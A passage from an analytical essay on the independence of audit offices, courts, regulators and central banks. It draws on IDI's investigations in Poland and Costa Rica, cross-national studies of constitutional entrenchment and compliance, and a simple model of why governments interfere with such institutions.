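In 2018 IDI set up a procedure for investigating threats to audit institutions, the SAI Independence Rapid Advocacy Mechanism (SIRAM). Auditors or outsiders can report a threat, but IDI opens a case only if the head of the institution agrees. IDI then gathers documents and testimony, compares the facts with the Mexico principles, publishes a response and monitors what follows. It opened 18 cases between 2018 and 2025, half of them in Europe.

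Marian Banaś became president of Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) in August 2019. In May 2021 NIK published a highly critical audit of the government's preparations for a postal election planned for 2020. Banaś asked the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI) for help in October 2021, complaining of pressure on NIK and of attacks on himself and his family by agencies that NIK audits. A prosecutor had also asked parliament to lift his immunity.

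IDI's *Assessment report on the allegations of systematic restrictions to the independence* (2023) focuses on NIK's ability to work rather than on the personal attacks. By law, NIK's council approves its annual audit plan and rules on objections from the most important state bodies. Besides NIK's senior managers, the council has 14 members, whom the speaker of the lower house of parliament appoints at the request of NIK's president. Banaś submitted 34 nominations between August 2019 and July 2022, and the speaker appointed seven people. None of those he nominated in 2021 or 2022 was appointed.

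The speaker argued that the constitution makes NIK subordinate to the lower house, and that the speaker could therefore reject a nominee and ask for another. Banaś replied that nobody had questioned the candidates' competence. He added that the speaker had never sent 14 of the nominations to the parliamentary committee that gives an opinion on them, although the speaker claimed to have referred every one.

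The speaker had a legal power to refuse, so the law itself was part of the problem. IDI considered that using this power to leave seats empty for years threatened NIK's independence, whatever the power's exact limits, but it did not decide how far NIK's subordination went. The speaker also refused consent for a new director general in February 2022, and much of the office's routine management then fell to Banaś.

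Some state-owned companies also resisted audits. Notes from Poland's *Independence of Poland's state audit office threatened, finds international audit body* (2023) reports that the energy company Orlen refused to cooperate because it considered the audits unlawful, and that the state audit office (NIK) sought criminal charges against it. NIK still had its constitutional mandate to audit businesses that use state property or money, but its auditors were waiting for documents.

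Parliament also cut nearly 51 million zloty from NIK's staff pay in the 2023 budget, according to NIK's *A shattering assessment report on system constraints on independence*. The labour inspectorate received a 15 per cent pay rise that year, so general austerity is a less convincing explanation for the cut. NIK says that about 35 per cent of its recruitment attempts had already failed in 2022, before the cut took effect, partly because candidates found the pay too low.

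IDI found that the restrictions affected three of the Mexico principles: the independence of NIK's leadership, its freedom to carry out audits and its access to information. It saw no formal grounds for finding a breach of the principle on resources. In its own account, NIK nevertheless lists four affected principles and calls this the worst result in SIRAM's history. This shows how an institution's description of its own treatment can be biased. IDI's evidence was also incomplete, because only two of the ten senior politicians and officials it wrote to replied.

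Banaś was still in office when IDI published its findings, and the constitutional guarantee of NIK's independence was unchanged. A researcher who measured actual independence by how often heads were replaced would have found no problem. Politicians could obstruct NIK's work by leaving posts vacant and reducing the pay budget, without dismissing Banaś or repealing anything, while the companies he wanted to audit withheld their files.

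### Costa Rica and the results of outside pressure

The World Bank gave Costa Rica's audit institution, the Office of the Comptroller General, a fairly high score of 8 or 8.5. But after the office later objected to several government projects, the presidency openly accused it of obstruction and of interpreting the law arbitrarily. In 2024 the government also proposed bills, known as the "Jaguar Law", that would have reduced the office's powers.

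Fourteen citizens asked IDI to investigate in July 2024. IDI concluded in its *Assessment Report on the Allegations of Infringements to the Independence* (2025) that the presidency's statements and practical obstacles had infringed the audit office's freedom to do its work, and that the bills threatened that freedom. IDI contacted 47 people and organisations, but only 14 gave testimony, none of them from the presidency or the rest of the executive. The finding about the statements is also open to dispute, since a president may disagree with an auditor without threatening or obstructing anyone. The bills are firmer evidence because they would have changed what the office could lawfully do.

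Before IDI reported in May 2025, the country's Supreme Court had already found some of the first bills unconstitutional, and the government had withdrawn them. The court therefore deserves more credit than IDI for stopping them. New versions were still under debate when the report appeared. IDI called on the executive to stop interfering and to involve the auditors in any reform, but it could not enforce either request.

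In Poland, IDI recommended that the authorities fill the vacancies on NIK's council, give auditors timely access to information and provide enough money. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2023) drew attention to the findings in a November statement, and the European Commission had also criticised the vacancies. This brought NIK support from abroad but no immediate relief. According to NIK, Banaś later told a meeting in Paris that the incomplete council had paralysed the institution since September 2023, four months after the date of IDI's report.

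Outside help has had some more modest results. In Kosovo, IDI's involvement in 2025 led to talks between the auditors and the judiciary. By its own account, IDI has also helped 12 audit institutions strengthen their legal frameworks. It postponed its planned evaluation of SIRAM from 2025 to 2026.

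## Whether constitutional entrenchment helps

Poland's constitution guaranteed the independence of the state audit office, but politicians obstructed its work anyway. Members of the US Federal Trade Commission had only a statute to protect them from dismissal, and the Supreme Court struck that protection down.

Entrenchment means making a legal guarantee harder to change than an ordinary law, usually by placing it in a constitution. Entrenchment might stop a government from repealing the guarantee and might also make officials more likely to obey it. The first effect can occur without the second, because officials can ignore a guarantee that stays in the constitution for decades. Most of the evidence is about courts, because constitutions usually have rules on judges, whereas most regulators depend on ordinary statutes.

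### Keeping the text in place

Constitutions differ greatly in how hard they are to change. In Israel, a simple majority in parliament can amend most of the Basic Laws that serve as the country's constitution. An amendment in the United States normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

A supermajority rule protects a guarantee of independence only while no government controls a supermajority. In late 2024 Mexico amended its constitution to abolish several autonomous bodies, including its competition, telecoms and freedom-of-information authorities. The governing party, Morena, and its allies had the required two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress, and most state legislatures quickly approved the change.

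Courts can also remove entrenched text. *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, cites Honduras, Nicaragua and Bolivia, where judges set aside constitutional limits on presidential terms so that the sitting president could run again. In Ukraine, the constitutional court struck down a constitutional revision that limited the president's powers, six years after parliament passed it. A president with a friendly constitutional court may therefore not need a supermajority to remove entrenched limits.

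In *Electoral Management Bodies as a Fourth Branch of Government* (2016), the Canadian law professor Michael Pal sees election commissions as a separate branch of government and argues that the constitution should protect their independence. Ministers and members of parliament compete in elections, so they have a conflict of interest when they write the rules for the body that runs them.

Britain's Elections Act 2022 shows the risk that concerns Pal, since it was an ordinary act of parliament, which a government with a majority can pass without the opposition's consent. But constitutional protection also preserves bad arrangements, as it did in Thailand once the junta and its allies controlled appointments. Langford and colleagues also found no clear benefit from writing an independent commission into the constitution. Pal's argument is strongest for countries that already have an impartial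 commission and want to keep it.

### Formal and actual independence of courts

If entrenchment makes officials obey, judges should be more independent in practice where the constitution protects them more. Studies of this link have produced conflicting results. Feld and Voigt's measures of formal and actual independence were only weakly correlated, and they found in 2003 that economic growth was related to the actual independence of courts but not to their formal independence. In 2007, Hayo and Voigt found that formal independence was the best single predictor of actual independence, although its effect was small. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton compared 13 measures and found no strong link.

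*Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* also lists a 2021 study by Katarzyna Metelska-Szaniawska and Jacek Lewkowicz as evidence of a weak negative link, but elsewhere describes it as finding no link. The study mainly tested whether post-socialist governments respected the civil rights in their constitutions, so it is only indirect evidence about judges. Governments generally did not respect rights more when the constitution listed more of them, but the text did seem to help in countries with more independent courts, stronger political competition or a more developed civil society.

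Most early studies compared countries at a single point in time. Hayo and Voigt (2018), in *The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence*, followed countries for up to 61 years. They scored each constitution on about two dozen points, such as who nominates the chief justice, how long judges serve and whether the government can cut their salaries. For actual independence, they used a latent trait estimate that Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton built from eight existing measures. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the estimated difference in actual independence between a country with the lowest formal score and one with the highest.

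| | 49 countries, 1955–2015 | 87 countries, 1975–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| All countries, allowing for slow change | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| OECD members in 1972 | 0.16 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Other countries | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Few countries differ by the full length of the scale. Countries whose constitutions score one standard deviation higher (0.23 in the longer sample) score only about 0.06 higher on actual independence.

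The estimates in the second row are much smaller because a country's courts are usually about as independent this year as they were last year. Sixty annual scores for one country therefore contain far less information than sixty separate cases would. Once Hayo and Voigt allowed for this, the link remained statistically significant but was too small to matter in practice.

The regressions also include no other explanatory factors. A country that becomes democratic may write stronger guarantees into its constitution and stop pressing judges at about the same time. The estimated effect of the constitutional text would then include the whole improvement. Hayo and Voigt found little sign that changes in practice lead to changes in the constitution, but this does not rule out a common cause such as democratisation.

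Measurement problems could distort the results in either direction. Some of the sources behind Linzer and Staton's estimate of actual independence also reflect formal rules, which could create a positive link between rules and practice where none exists. Feld and Voigt, however, treated any change to the legal rules as a sign of low actual independence, so a country that strengthened the protection of its judges would score lower on actual independence.

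Among long-standing OECD members, many of which have respected their courts for generations, constitutional detail makes little difference. *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* cites Jerg Gutmann and Voigt, who found a similar pattern, with no correlation worldwide, a negative one among democracies and a positive one among non-democracies. The groups may differ because countries with high social trust can have independent courts without needing many written safeguards, just as Denmark has trusted elections without an independent commission.

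Hayo and Voigt, in *Judicial Independence*, studied the gap itself with data for 1950 to 2018. They report that formal independence very often exceeds actual independence. The gap tends to be smaller in democracies and in countries with more veto players or a freer press, and larger where corruption is worse. As with regulators, the finding that formal independence exceeds actual independence depends on how the scores are scaled. In the data behind the table, formal independence averaged 0.27 over the longer period and actual independence averaged 0.57, which would suggest the opposite.

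An earlier version of *Judicial Independence*, which used data only up to 2003, linked having a procedure for amending the constitution to a smaller gap. This is weak evidence that entrenchment helps, because an amendment procedure can be very easy to use.

### Rules on choosing and removing judges

Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, proposed that some legal protections work only in combination. If a constitution bars the president from dismissing judges but lets the president choose them alone, the president can fill the court with allies, whom the ban then protects. If several bodies share the choice of judges but the president can dismiss any judge, the court may start out neutral, but its judges have good reason to avoid rulings that displease the president.

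An index that adds up protections would hide this effect. It would give each of these two courts one point and a court with both protections two, even if the courts with one protection were no freer than a court with none.

Melton and Ginsburg took their data on formal rules from the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database that codes the text of national constitutions. They scored each type of protection separately, including the selection, tenure, removal and pay of judges, and tested the rules both individually and in combination. They used Linzer and Staton's estimate to measure independence in practice.

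Only the rules on selecting and removing judges, in combination, improved independence in practice. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries where other institutions could check the executive. Hayo and Voigt summarise the same study as finding no significant link between any of the usual protections and independence in practice. Both descriptions can be right, since a rule may have no clear effect alone and still matter alongside another. Hayo and Voigt also point to a figure in the study as a sign that practice may sometimes change before the constitution does.

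Testing many combinations of rules will eventually turn up one that appears to work by chance. Melton and Ginsburg had a theoretical reason to expect combinations to matter, which makes a chance finding less of a concern. Their result also fits what happened at Thailand's election commission and at European regulators, where secure terms did not keep political allies out.

The finding concerns which rules a constitution contains, and does not show that the same rules would work less well in an ordinary statute. To test entrenchment itself, researchers need to compare constitutions that are hard to amend with ones that are easy to amend.

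### Rigid constitutions and assertive courts

*Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* makes this comparison. It considers judges who want to rule against the government but do not want politicians to overturn their ruling. Suppose a court blocks a cut in pensions. If the judges relied on an ordinary statute, the governing majority can pass a new one, but if they relied on the constitution, the government has to amend it and may need the votes of an opposition party that likes the ruling. The more actors must agree to an amendment, and the further apart their preferences are, the more rulings judges can make without fear of being overruled.

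A rigid constitution gives judges this freedom, but judges who share the government's views will uphold its laws anyway. The chapter therefore predicts that courts will rarely strike down the government's laws where the constitution is easy to amend, and will do so more often on average, but with more variation, where it is hard to amend.

The study measures constitutional rigidity with an index by the political scientist George Tsebelis, based on the veto players whose consent an amendment requires. Scores range from 0.5 in Israel to 1.489 in the United States among the countries studied. It measures independence as the share of rulings on the current government's laws and decisions in which the highest constitutional court found against the government. If the US Supreme Court had struck down President Obama's health care law while he was in office, the ruling would have counted, but the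 same ruling under President Trump would not have, because it might have pleased his government.

The rulings come from a database that covers at least 200 constitutional cases per country from 2003, or all of them where there were fewer. Thirty democracies had usable data. The model is

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε, where the variance of ε = exp(α₀ + α₁x)

Here y is the share of rulings against the government, x is rigidity, and z is 1 if the country has a separate constitutional court and 0 if not. A positive β₁ means that courts in more rigid systems rule against the government more often. A positive α₁ means that this share varies more among courts in more rigid systems.

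The estimate for β₁, the coefficient on rigidity, was 0.462 (p = 0.038). Croatia scores 0.70 for rigidity and Chile 1.19, so the model predicts that Chile's court will rule against the government about 23 percentage points more often, if both countries have the same type of court. The actual shares were 24 per cent in Croatia and 20 per cent in Chile, so rigidity leaves a lot of the variation unexplained. The estimate for α₁ was positive, as predicted, but not statistically significant (p = 0.268).

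Some countries had very few rulings. Canada scores 100 per cent and Israel 0 per cent on the basis of one ruling each, and the regression gives each as much weight as Belgium, which had 422. The simple correlation between rigidity and the share of rulings against the government is about 0.32 across all 30 countries. Among the 20 countries with at least ten rulings, it is about 0.23, which could easily be due to chance.

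A rigid constitution may also change how governments behave. A government that knows it cannot reverse a ruling has more reason to consult its lawyers before it legislates, so the court will have less to strike down. This would hide some of the benefit of rigidity. The chapter acknowledges that nobody can tell from a ruling in the government's favour whether the judges agreed, were afraid or had already got their way.

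Research within single countries points in the same direction. Mexico's Supreme Court became more willing to strike down the sitting government's laws after the long-ruling PRI lost the presidency in 2000 and power was divided among more parties. But the difficulty of amending the constitution may not be the reason, because divided power also makes it harder for politicians to punish judges in other ways, such as cutting their budget.

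The study covers only democracies, on the assumption that their governments usually obey court rulings. It is therefore evidence that entrenchment makes judges bolder, but it does not test whether entrenchment makes officials more likely to obey them.

Poland and Israel fit the theory poorly. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) describes how governments in both countries tried to limit courts that obstructed them. Poland's government largely succeeded in eroding judicial independence, while Israel's courts resisted, although attempts to restrict them continue. Constitutional rigidity alone would suggest the opposite outcome, since Poland scores 0.83 and Israel has the lowest score in the sample.

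Poland's hard-to-amend constitution did little to protect judges once the government controlled the court that interpreted it. The Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, never had the votes to amend the constitution by itself. It used ordinary statutes to change how judges were appointed and disciplined, and took control of the constitutional court that could have blocked them. In Israel, parliament amended a Basic Law in 2023 to limit judges' review of government decisions, but the Supreme Court struck the amendment down in January 2024.

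### Matching constitutional text to practice

In 2013 David Law and Mila Versteeg compared constitutions with government practice across a much wider range of rules. They used 729 constitutions that 188 countries had adopted between 1946 and 2010, and looked at 15 rights, from a ban on torture to the right to education. For each of these rights in its constitution, a country received up to one point if the government respected it in practice. They divided the country's points by the number of these rights in its constitution to get the share of its promises that it kept.

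Law and Versteeg call a constitution a "sham" if it contains at least 10 of the 15 rights and the government respects no more than half of them. A country with 12 of the rights and 5 points for practice would score 0.42 (5 divided by 12) and count as a sham. Of the 26 post-socialist constitutions they scored, they classified six as shams, including those of Russia, Belarus and Uzbekistan. Slovenia and the Czech Republic, with similarly long lists of rights, scored 0.96. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to whether a government will honour it.

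Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, extended this approach to 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. They note that Law and Versteeg had to combine five sources on practice and use rough substitutes, such as life expectancy for the right to health. Their database takes all its data on constitutional text from the Comparative Constitutions Project and all its data on practice from V-Dem's expert ratings.

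It covers 14 rules in four groups: property rights and the rule of law (which includes judicial independence), political rights, civil rights, and basic human rights. For each rule and year, a country gets

- 1 if the rule is in the constitution and the government follows it;
- 0 if the rule is in the constitution and the government does not follow it;
- 0.5 if the rule is not in the constitution.

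A government counts as following a rule if V-Dem's experts place it in one of the top two categories, usually out of five. For example, a government that arbitrarily refuses permission for a peaceful gathering in rare cases can still count as following the rule on freedom of assembly. For judicial independence, both the high court and the lower courts must be in the top two categories.

The value of 0.5 makes the score depend on how much a country has promised. The table compares the two scoring methods for imaginary countries using a simple average of the 14 rules, whereas the real database gives some rules more weight than others.

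| Country's constitution | Share of promises kept | Average with 0.5 for missing rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rules, all followed | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 1 rule, followed | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1 rule, broken | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 5 rules, all broken | 0.00 | 0.32 |

The two methods give similar results in the real data, with a correlation of 0.92. V-Dem also asks its experts directly whether the executive respects the constitution, but their answers correlate with the new scores at only about 0.7. Gutmann and colleagues distrust the direct question because nobody knows what the experts have in mind when they answer it. Experts rated compliance in Algeria and Angola before independence, when neither country had a national constitution, and they rated China above the United States for 2020.

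Compliance with constitutions rose over the long term, mostly around 1990, at the end of the Cold War. According to the ECC-project, the research programme behind the database, Denmark and Norway follow their constitutions in every detail, while Pakistan, Russia and Zimbabwe carry out only a few of their constitutional promises.

Democracy is the strongest predictor of compliance, with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.26 for income per person. The link is partly true by definition, because the 14 rules include free speech, free media and the right to form parties, without which a country would hardly count as a democracy. Parliamentary and mixed democracies comply most, and military dictatorships least. The number of rules in the constitution has no significant correlation with compliance, so countries with more rules do not seem to follow a smaller share of them.

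The type of right a constitution protects may matter more than the number of rights. Adam Chilton and Versteeg found in 2016 that governments respected the right to form parties and the right to join unions more when the constitution included them, but found no such effect for freedom of expression or freedom of movement. They argue that parties and unions have members, money and a strong interest in defending the clause that protects them, while a person stopped by police at a roadblock usually has to act alone. An audit office or election commission is also an organisation with an interest in defending its own guarantee, but it has no mass membership that could protest on its behalf.

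### Clauses against would-be autocrats

Gutmann and colleagues also tested four features of constitutions, comparing each country with itself over time and allowing for worldwide trends. Compliance was significantly higher when the constitution allowed a head of state or government to be dismissed for violating it. An oath to uphold the constitution made no significant difference. They did not find lower compliance with longer constitutions or with those modelled on a foreign one.

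Gutmann and colleagues conclude that a constitution can improve compliance if it threatens leaders with a severe penalty. This is plausible, since leaders usually face no penalty for breaking an oath. But a country may add a dismissal clause as it turns away from authoritarian rule, when compliance would have risen anyway. Gutmann and colleagues accept that the result needs a more rigorous test.

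In *Militant Constitutionalism*, Gutmann and Voigt (2019) asked whether constitutional rules can stop a leader who is trying to dismantle democracy. They proposed several ways to make constitutions more resistant, but called the evidence "sobering". Many rules that look attractive on paper showed little sign of making constitutions more resilient.

This does not contradict the result for dismissal clauses, because most breaches of a constitution are not attempts to overthrow it. The risk of losing office may deter a prime minister from issuing an unlawful decree. A president who already controls parliament and the constitutional court has much less to fear from the same clause, since in most countries those bodies would have to carry out the dismissal.

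## Why governments keep or break the guarantee

Some leaders interfere with an institution despite a strong law protecting its independence, while others respect that independence even when they have the votes, or the friendly judges, to get away with interfering. Voigt (2020), in *Mind the Gap*, found little research on why governments comply with their constitutions, and much of the work on independence concerns courts. The main explanations differ over what deters leaders from interfering: their own uncertain future, other politicians, the public, or foreign partners.

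### Insurance against losing office

A governing party has little use for an independent court if it expects to stay in power forever, but it may want one if it expects to lose, because the judges who restrain it now will later restrain its opponents. The American legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner put forward this insurance theory in 1975. Mexico seems to fit the theory, since President Ernesto Zedillo expanded the Supreme Court's power to review laws in 1994 and his party lost the presidency six years later.

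Dictators have more to lose, since a fallen ruler may face prison, exile or execution. In *The “Case” for Independent Courts*, Davis (2024) tested whether autocrats tolerate freer courts when their position looks insecure. Davis first estimated each regime's risk of collapse in a given year from factors the ruler can observe, namely his age, the level of civil unrest and whether the economy was in crisis. Davis then compared that risk with how independent the courts were in practice, allowing for national income, the type of regime, the age of the court and the ruler's time in office.

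Across 2,212 country-years between 1960 and 2010, each extra unit of estimated risk was associated with a 0.015 rise in judicial independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is statistically significant but small. For comparison, single-party rule was associated with a rise of 0.039.

The design also leaves room for other explanations. The published results show no sign that Davis compared each country with itself over time, so the link may reflect lasting differences between countries. Civil unrest is part of the risk measure and could affect judges directly. Davis also defines an economic crisis as any change in GDP of more than 3 per cent, which, taken literally, would include booms. Rulers who had been in office longer had slightly more independent courts, which fits poorly with the theory that insecurity makes rulers tolerant. Davis knows of no natural experiment that could test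 between these explanations.

Independent courts are useful to leaders as insurance only if they protect them after they leave office, and a successor who ignores judges would remove that protection. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, pointed out that researchers had seldom tested whether independent courts do protect former leaders.

Fear of losing power can also lead governments to weaken independence. The political scientist Maria Popova argues in *Judges and Politicians* that in regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, political competition makes courts less independent, because a weak government needs obedient judges more than a strong one does. *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, a study of 97 democracies, makes a similar argument about developing democracies, where politicians may have less reason to fear a public reaction.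 This view differs from the insurance theory on whether a leader who feels threatened will prepare for defeat or try to prevent it. Insurance should therefore protect election commissions least, because controlling the commission may keep the leader in office.

### Politicians who withhold their agreement

Veto players, whose consent a government needs in order to act, can protect an institution even when no one in the government fears losing the next election. Suppose a prime minister needs a coalition partner's consent to dismiss a regulator. The partner gains little from a regulator who obeys the prime minister's party, so it may refuse even if the coalition is certain to be re-elected.

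Boston's *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* models this process formally and tests the model on democracies. Courts were more independent in practice where legislative seats were divided among more parties. In the model, this competition for seats affects judicial independence regardless of how likely a change of government is. Similarly, Hanretty and Koop found that fewer heads of European regulators left office after a change of government where there were more veto players.

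When politicians let a central bank set interest rates, its decisions stand until they agree to overturn them. Disagreement among the politicians therefore protects the bank's decisions, which can make a divided government's promises more credible. But Philip Keefer and David Stasavage show in *The limits of delegation* that veto players, the actors who can block a change in policy, make promises more credible only under certain conditions. It matters, for instance, which of them controls the agenda.

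This explanation does not cover the many kinds of interference that need nobody else's agreement. For example, the speaker of Poland's lower house acted alone when he left seats on the audit office's council empty. More veto players can even make vacancies last longer, since more people must approve each candidate.

A leader's own party can also refuse to cooperate, unless it exists mainly to serve the leader. *Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examined such personalist parties in democracies from 1991 to 2020. Governments with more personalist parties were more likely to press the central bank in public, nearly always for looser monetary policy, and to start legal changes that reduced its autonomy. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for populism. This suggests that counting the parties in government can miss an important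 check on the leader, although leaders who already want more control may also be more likely to build personalist parties.

### Reputation

Daniel Carpenter's explanation starts with the agency's own actions. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) compares US government departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture convinced many different groups, across party lines, that they could provide services nobody else could. Politicians then deferred to the two departments, even on policies they would not have chosen themselves, because a fight would have angered their own supporters. The Interior Department never built this kind of support. None of the three had the legal protection of an independent commission, so the theory can explain why some institutions are freer in practice than on paper.

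Reputation takes time to earn, which leaves a new institution exposed to interference. It is also hard to tell whether reputation protects independence, because an agency free of interference may do better work and so earn a better reputation. If reputation did protect independence and simply grew with age, older regulators should be more independent, but Hanretty and Koop found that they were not.

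An agency may also have a good reputation with only half the country. Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025), in *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, surveyed Americans on the day of President Trump's 2025 inauguration. Respondents' political alignment significantly shaped their views of the Federal Reserve, including how independent and trustworthy they thought it was.

### Whether voters punish an attack

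Reputation protects an institution from elected politicians only if voters act on it. Driscoll and Nelson, in *The Costs of Court Curbing*, tested this with the US Supreme Court, which had enjoyed high public support for decades. In August 2021 they told 2,000 Americans about a fictional senator who supported a plan to stop the Court from hearing cases on issues such as abortion and school prayer, opposed the plan, or only praised the Court. Respondents then divided $1,000 in donations between the senator, his challenger and a different Senate race.

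When respondents did not know the senator's party, he received $132 less for supporting the plan than for opposing it, and his challenger received $134 more. When he belonged to their own party, he received $104 less, but only $29 of that went to his challenger and the rest went to the other race. Respondents disapproved of their own side's attack on the Court, but most would not give money to defeat it. When he belonged to the opposing party, his position made no significant difference, since they gave him very little anyway.

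In an experiment in November 2019, 1,000 respondents chose between pairs of candidates who differed in party, policies and whether they supported an attack on the Court. Supporting an attack reduced a candidate's chance of winning a respondent's vote by about 4 percentage points, while belonging to the respondent's party raised it by about 25. The reduction was 15 points among the third of respondents who thought most highly of the Court, and the researchers detected no reduction among the other two thirds.

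Four points would decide only a close race, and Driscoll and Nelson note that half of the winners of open congressional seats get more than 60 per cent of the vote. An audit office or a telecoms regulator is much less famous than the Supreme Court, so attacking one would probably lose a politician fewer votes.

Politicians can also disguise what they are doing. In separate experiments on plans to add judges to a court, Nelson and Driscoll found that a politician could reduce the backlash by describing the plan in apolitical terms.

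European voters seem somewhat more protective of judicial independence. In *Citizens' Commitment to Judicial Independence*, Engst and Gschwend asked 11,352 people in nine countries to choose between pairs of imaginary reforms to their highest court. Each reform had a randomly chosen sponsor and came with a warning from the judges that varied in strength. The least popular reform would have let the government name half of the judges. On average, even government supporters preferred a harmless reform that gave the court more administrative staff.

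People were less alert to threats that came through parliament. A rule requiring all judges to win a new parliamentary vote every three years was only about 3 percentage points less popular than extra staff, although it would give judges a strong reason to please the majority. Government supporters were more willing to let the government choose judges in polarised countries such as Hungary and Poland, and the judges' warnings had less effect where people trusted the court less. These two patterns are tentative because they are based on only nine countries, but they suggest that public support may be weakest where courts most need it.

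Voters may not know who would gain if an institution lost its independence. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, surveyed 1,500 Americans in August 2024. About 30 per cent wanted the Federal Reserve to have less independence, and fewer than 20 per cent wanted it to have more. Support for the Fed's independence rose by 0.24 standard deviations when respondents were told that the president would probably gain the power it lost.

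The effect was weaker when respondents also read that their own party's candidate was likely to win. After the election, the researchers surveyed 1,022 of the same people again and found that Democrats had become more supportive of the Fed's independence and Republicans less so. Other events in those three months may have contributed, but it is hard to think of one that would have moved the two parties in opposite directions. A president's supporters therefore seem least inclined to defend an institution while he has the power to attack it.

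All these experiments measure what people say in a survey, where changing sides is free.

### Outside anchors

Foreign partners can penalise a government when nobody at home will. A lender such as the IMF can withhold the next instalment of a loan, and the European Union can refuse to admit a country. A treaty is also harder for a government to change than its own laws, because the other parties have to agree.

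The effect of such pressure is hard to isolate because a government that applies to join the EU may already have decided to interfere less with public institutions. The application would then reflect its restraint more than cause it.

Outside pressure is often temporary. The EU loses its strongest threat once a country joins, and a lender loses its leverage when the borrower no longer needs the money. Hungary joined the EU in 2004. DiGiuseppe and colleagues recount that Viktor Orbán's government later publicly attacked the central bank's governor, András Simor, to make him resign, and filled the bank's board with loyalists. International lenders had also encouraged reform in Latin America. *Central bank independence in Latin America* (Bodea and Garriga, 2022) describes countries there that have since taken back, to different degrees, the power they had delegated to central banks. These cases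 show that reforms can be reversed, but not that the end of outside pressure was the cause.

The EU keeps some leverage over countries after they join. Poland, which also joined in 2004, introduced disciplinary chambers in 2019 that could cut judges' pay or end their careers. The government announced in 2021 that it would abolish them, but only after the European Court of Justice ruled against the system. A country still waiting to join might have dropped the plan at the first warning.

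### When a stronger statute changes the choice

A simple model brings these explanations together. A government interferes when

G > p × F + C

Whether a government interferes with an institution depends on what it gains, how likely it is that people who could punish it find out, what penalty they would impose, and how hard it is to get round the law. Veto players and courts that officials obey make the law harder to get round, and a rigid constitution makes the guarantee harder to repeal. A free press makes discovery more likely. The penalty comes from voters, lenders and investors, and an article from Michigan State University lists market reactions and higher inflation among the consequences of attacking a central bank. A leader who may need the institution's protection later has less to gain from weakening it now.

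Suppose a government wants to stop a regulator from investigating its allies. It can dismiss the regulator's head, which would end the investigation, or cut the regulator's budget, which would only slow it down. The numbers in this example are invented and stand for points of political support.

| Channel | Gain | Chance × penalty | Cost of getting round the law | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
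| Dismissal, weak statute | 10 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Dismissal, strong statute | 10 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 5 | −2.2 |
| Budget cut, unprotected budget | 5 | 0.25 × 8 = 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Budget cut, protected budget | 5 | 0.25 × 8 = 2.0 | 4 | −1.0 |

Under the weak statute, the government dismisses the head because it gains more from that than from cutting the budget. If parliament then requires a hearing and lets the head appeal to a court, the government no longer gains from dismissal. It still gains from a budget cut, so it cuts the budget instead. This switch is the seesaw effect. The stronger statute still helps, since the investigation slows down instead of stopping. The government leaves the regulator alone only when the law protects the budget as well.

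Whether a government dismisses the head depends as much on the size of its gain as on the law. If dismissal were the only channel, the stronger statute would change the decision only for governments whose gain lay between 8.2 and 12.2. A government with 7 points to gain would not dismiss the head even under the weak statute, while one with 20 to gain, perhaps because it faces defeat and wants control of the election commission, would do so under either.

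Publicity can replace some legal protection. If the government had to publish its reasons for any budget cut, the chance of detection might rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The expected penalty would double to 4, and the government would lose more than it gained from the cut, even without further protection for the budget. But this works only if somebody is willing to punish the government. If loyal voters reduced the penalty from 8 to 2, the government would lose 3 points from the same cut and gain 5. The experiments on party loyalty suggest that such leniency is a realistic worry.

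The head of the agency can make the same calculation and concede just enough to avoid dismissal. Under the weak statute, giving ministers 2 points' worth of what they want reduces their remaining gain from dismissal to 8, just below the cost of 8.2. The head then keeps the job, and a researcher who counts dismissals would judge the agency independent. A stronger statute raises the cost of dismissal, so the head has less need to make such concessions, but the turnover rate would not show this benefit.

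Real governments do not know these numbers and may badly misjudge them. The model also does not show how common each situation is, which only evidence from real institutions can establish.

### Why the effect of a law is hard to establish

Governments choose their own laws, so countries with strong guarantees differ from the rest in ways that also affect how their governments behave. This selection problem can make a law look less or more effective than it is.

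Suppose judges in a high-trust country score 0.8 for actual independence without a strong legal guarantee, while judges in a low-trust country would score 0.4 without one. The low-trust country adopts a strong guarantee, which raises its score to 0.55. A researcher who compares the two countries will find that the one with the strong guarantee scores 0.25 lower, even though the guarantee raised its score by 0.15. Such differences in trust may explain the negative correlation that Engst and Gschwend cite between formal and actual independence in European countries.

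The opposite error, overstating a law's effect, arises when reformers adopt laws requiring what they would have done anyway. Suppose a new democratic government stops pressuring judges by telephone and, in the same year, writes their independence into the constitution. Actual independence rises by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.7, but the law accounts for only 0.05 of the increase. A researcher who simply compared the years before and after would attribute the whole increase to the law.

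Country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times, deal with the first problem. They do not account for other changes that happen alongside a change in the law, so the case of the democratic reformer would still mislead a researcher. Countries that never changed their law also provide no information about its effect, and when laws change rarely, the estimate depends on a few reforms.

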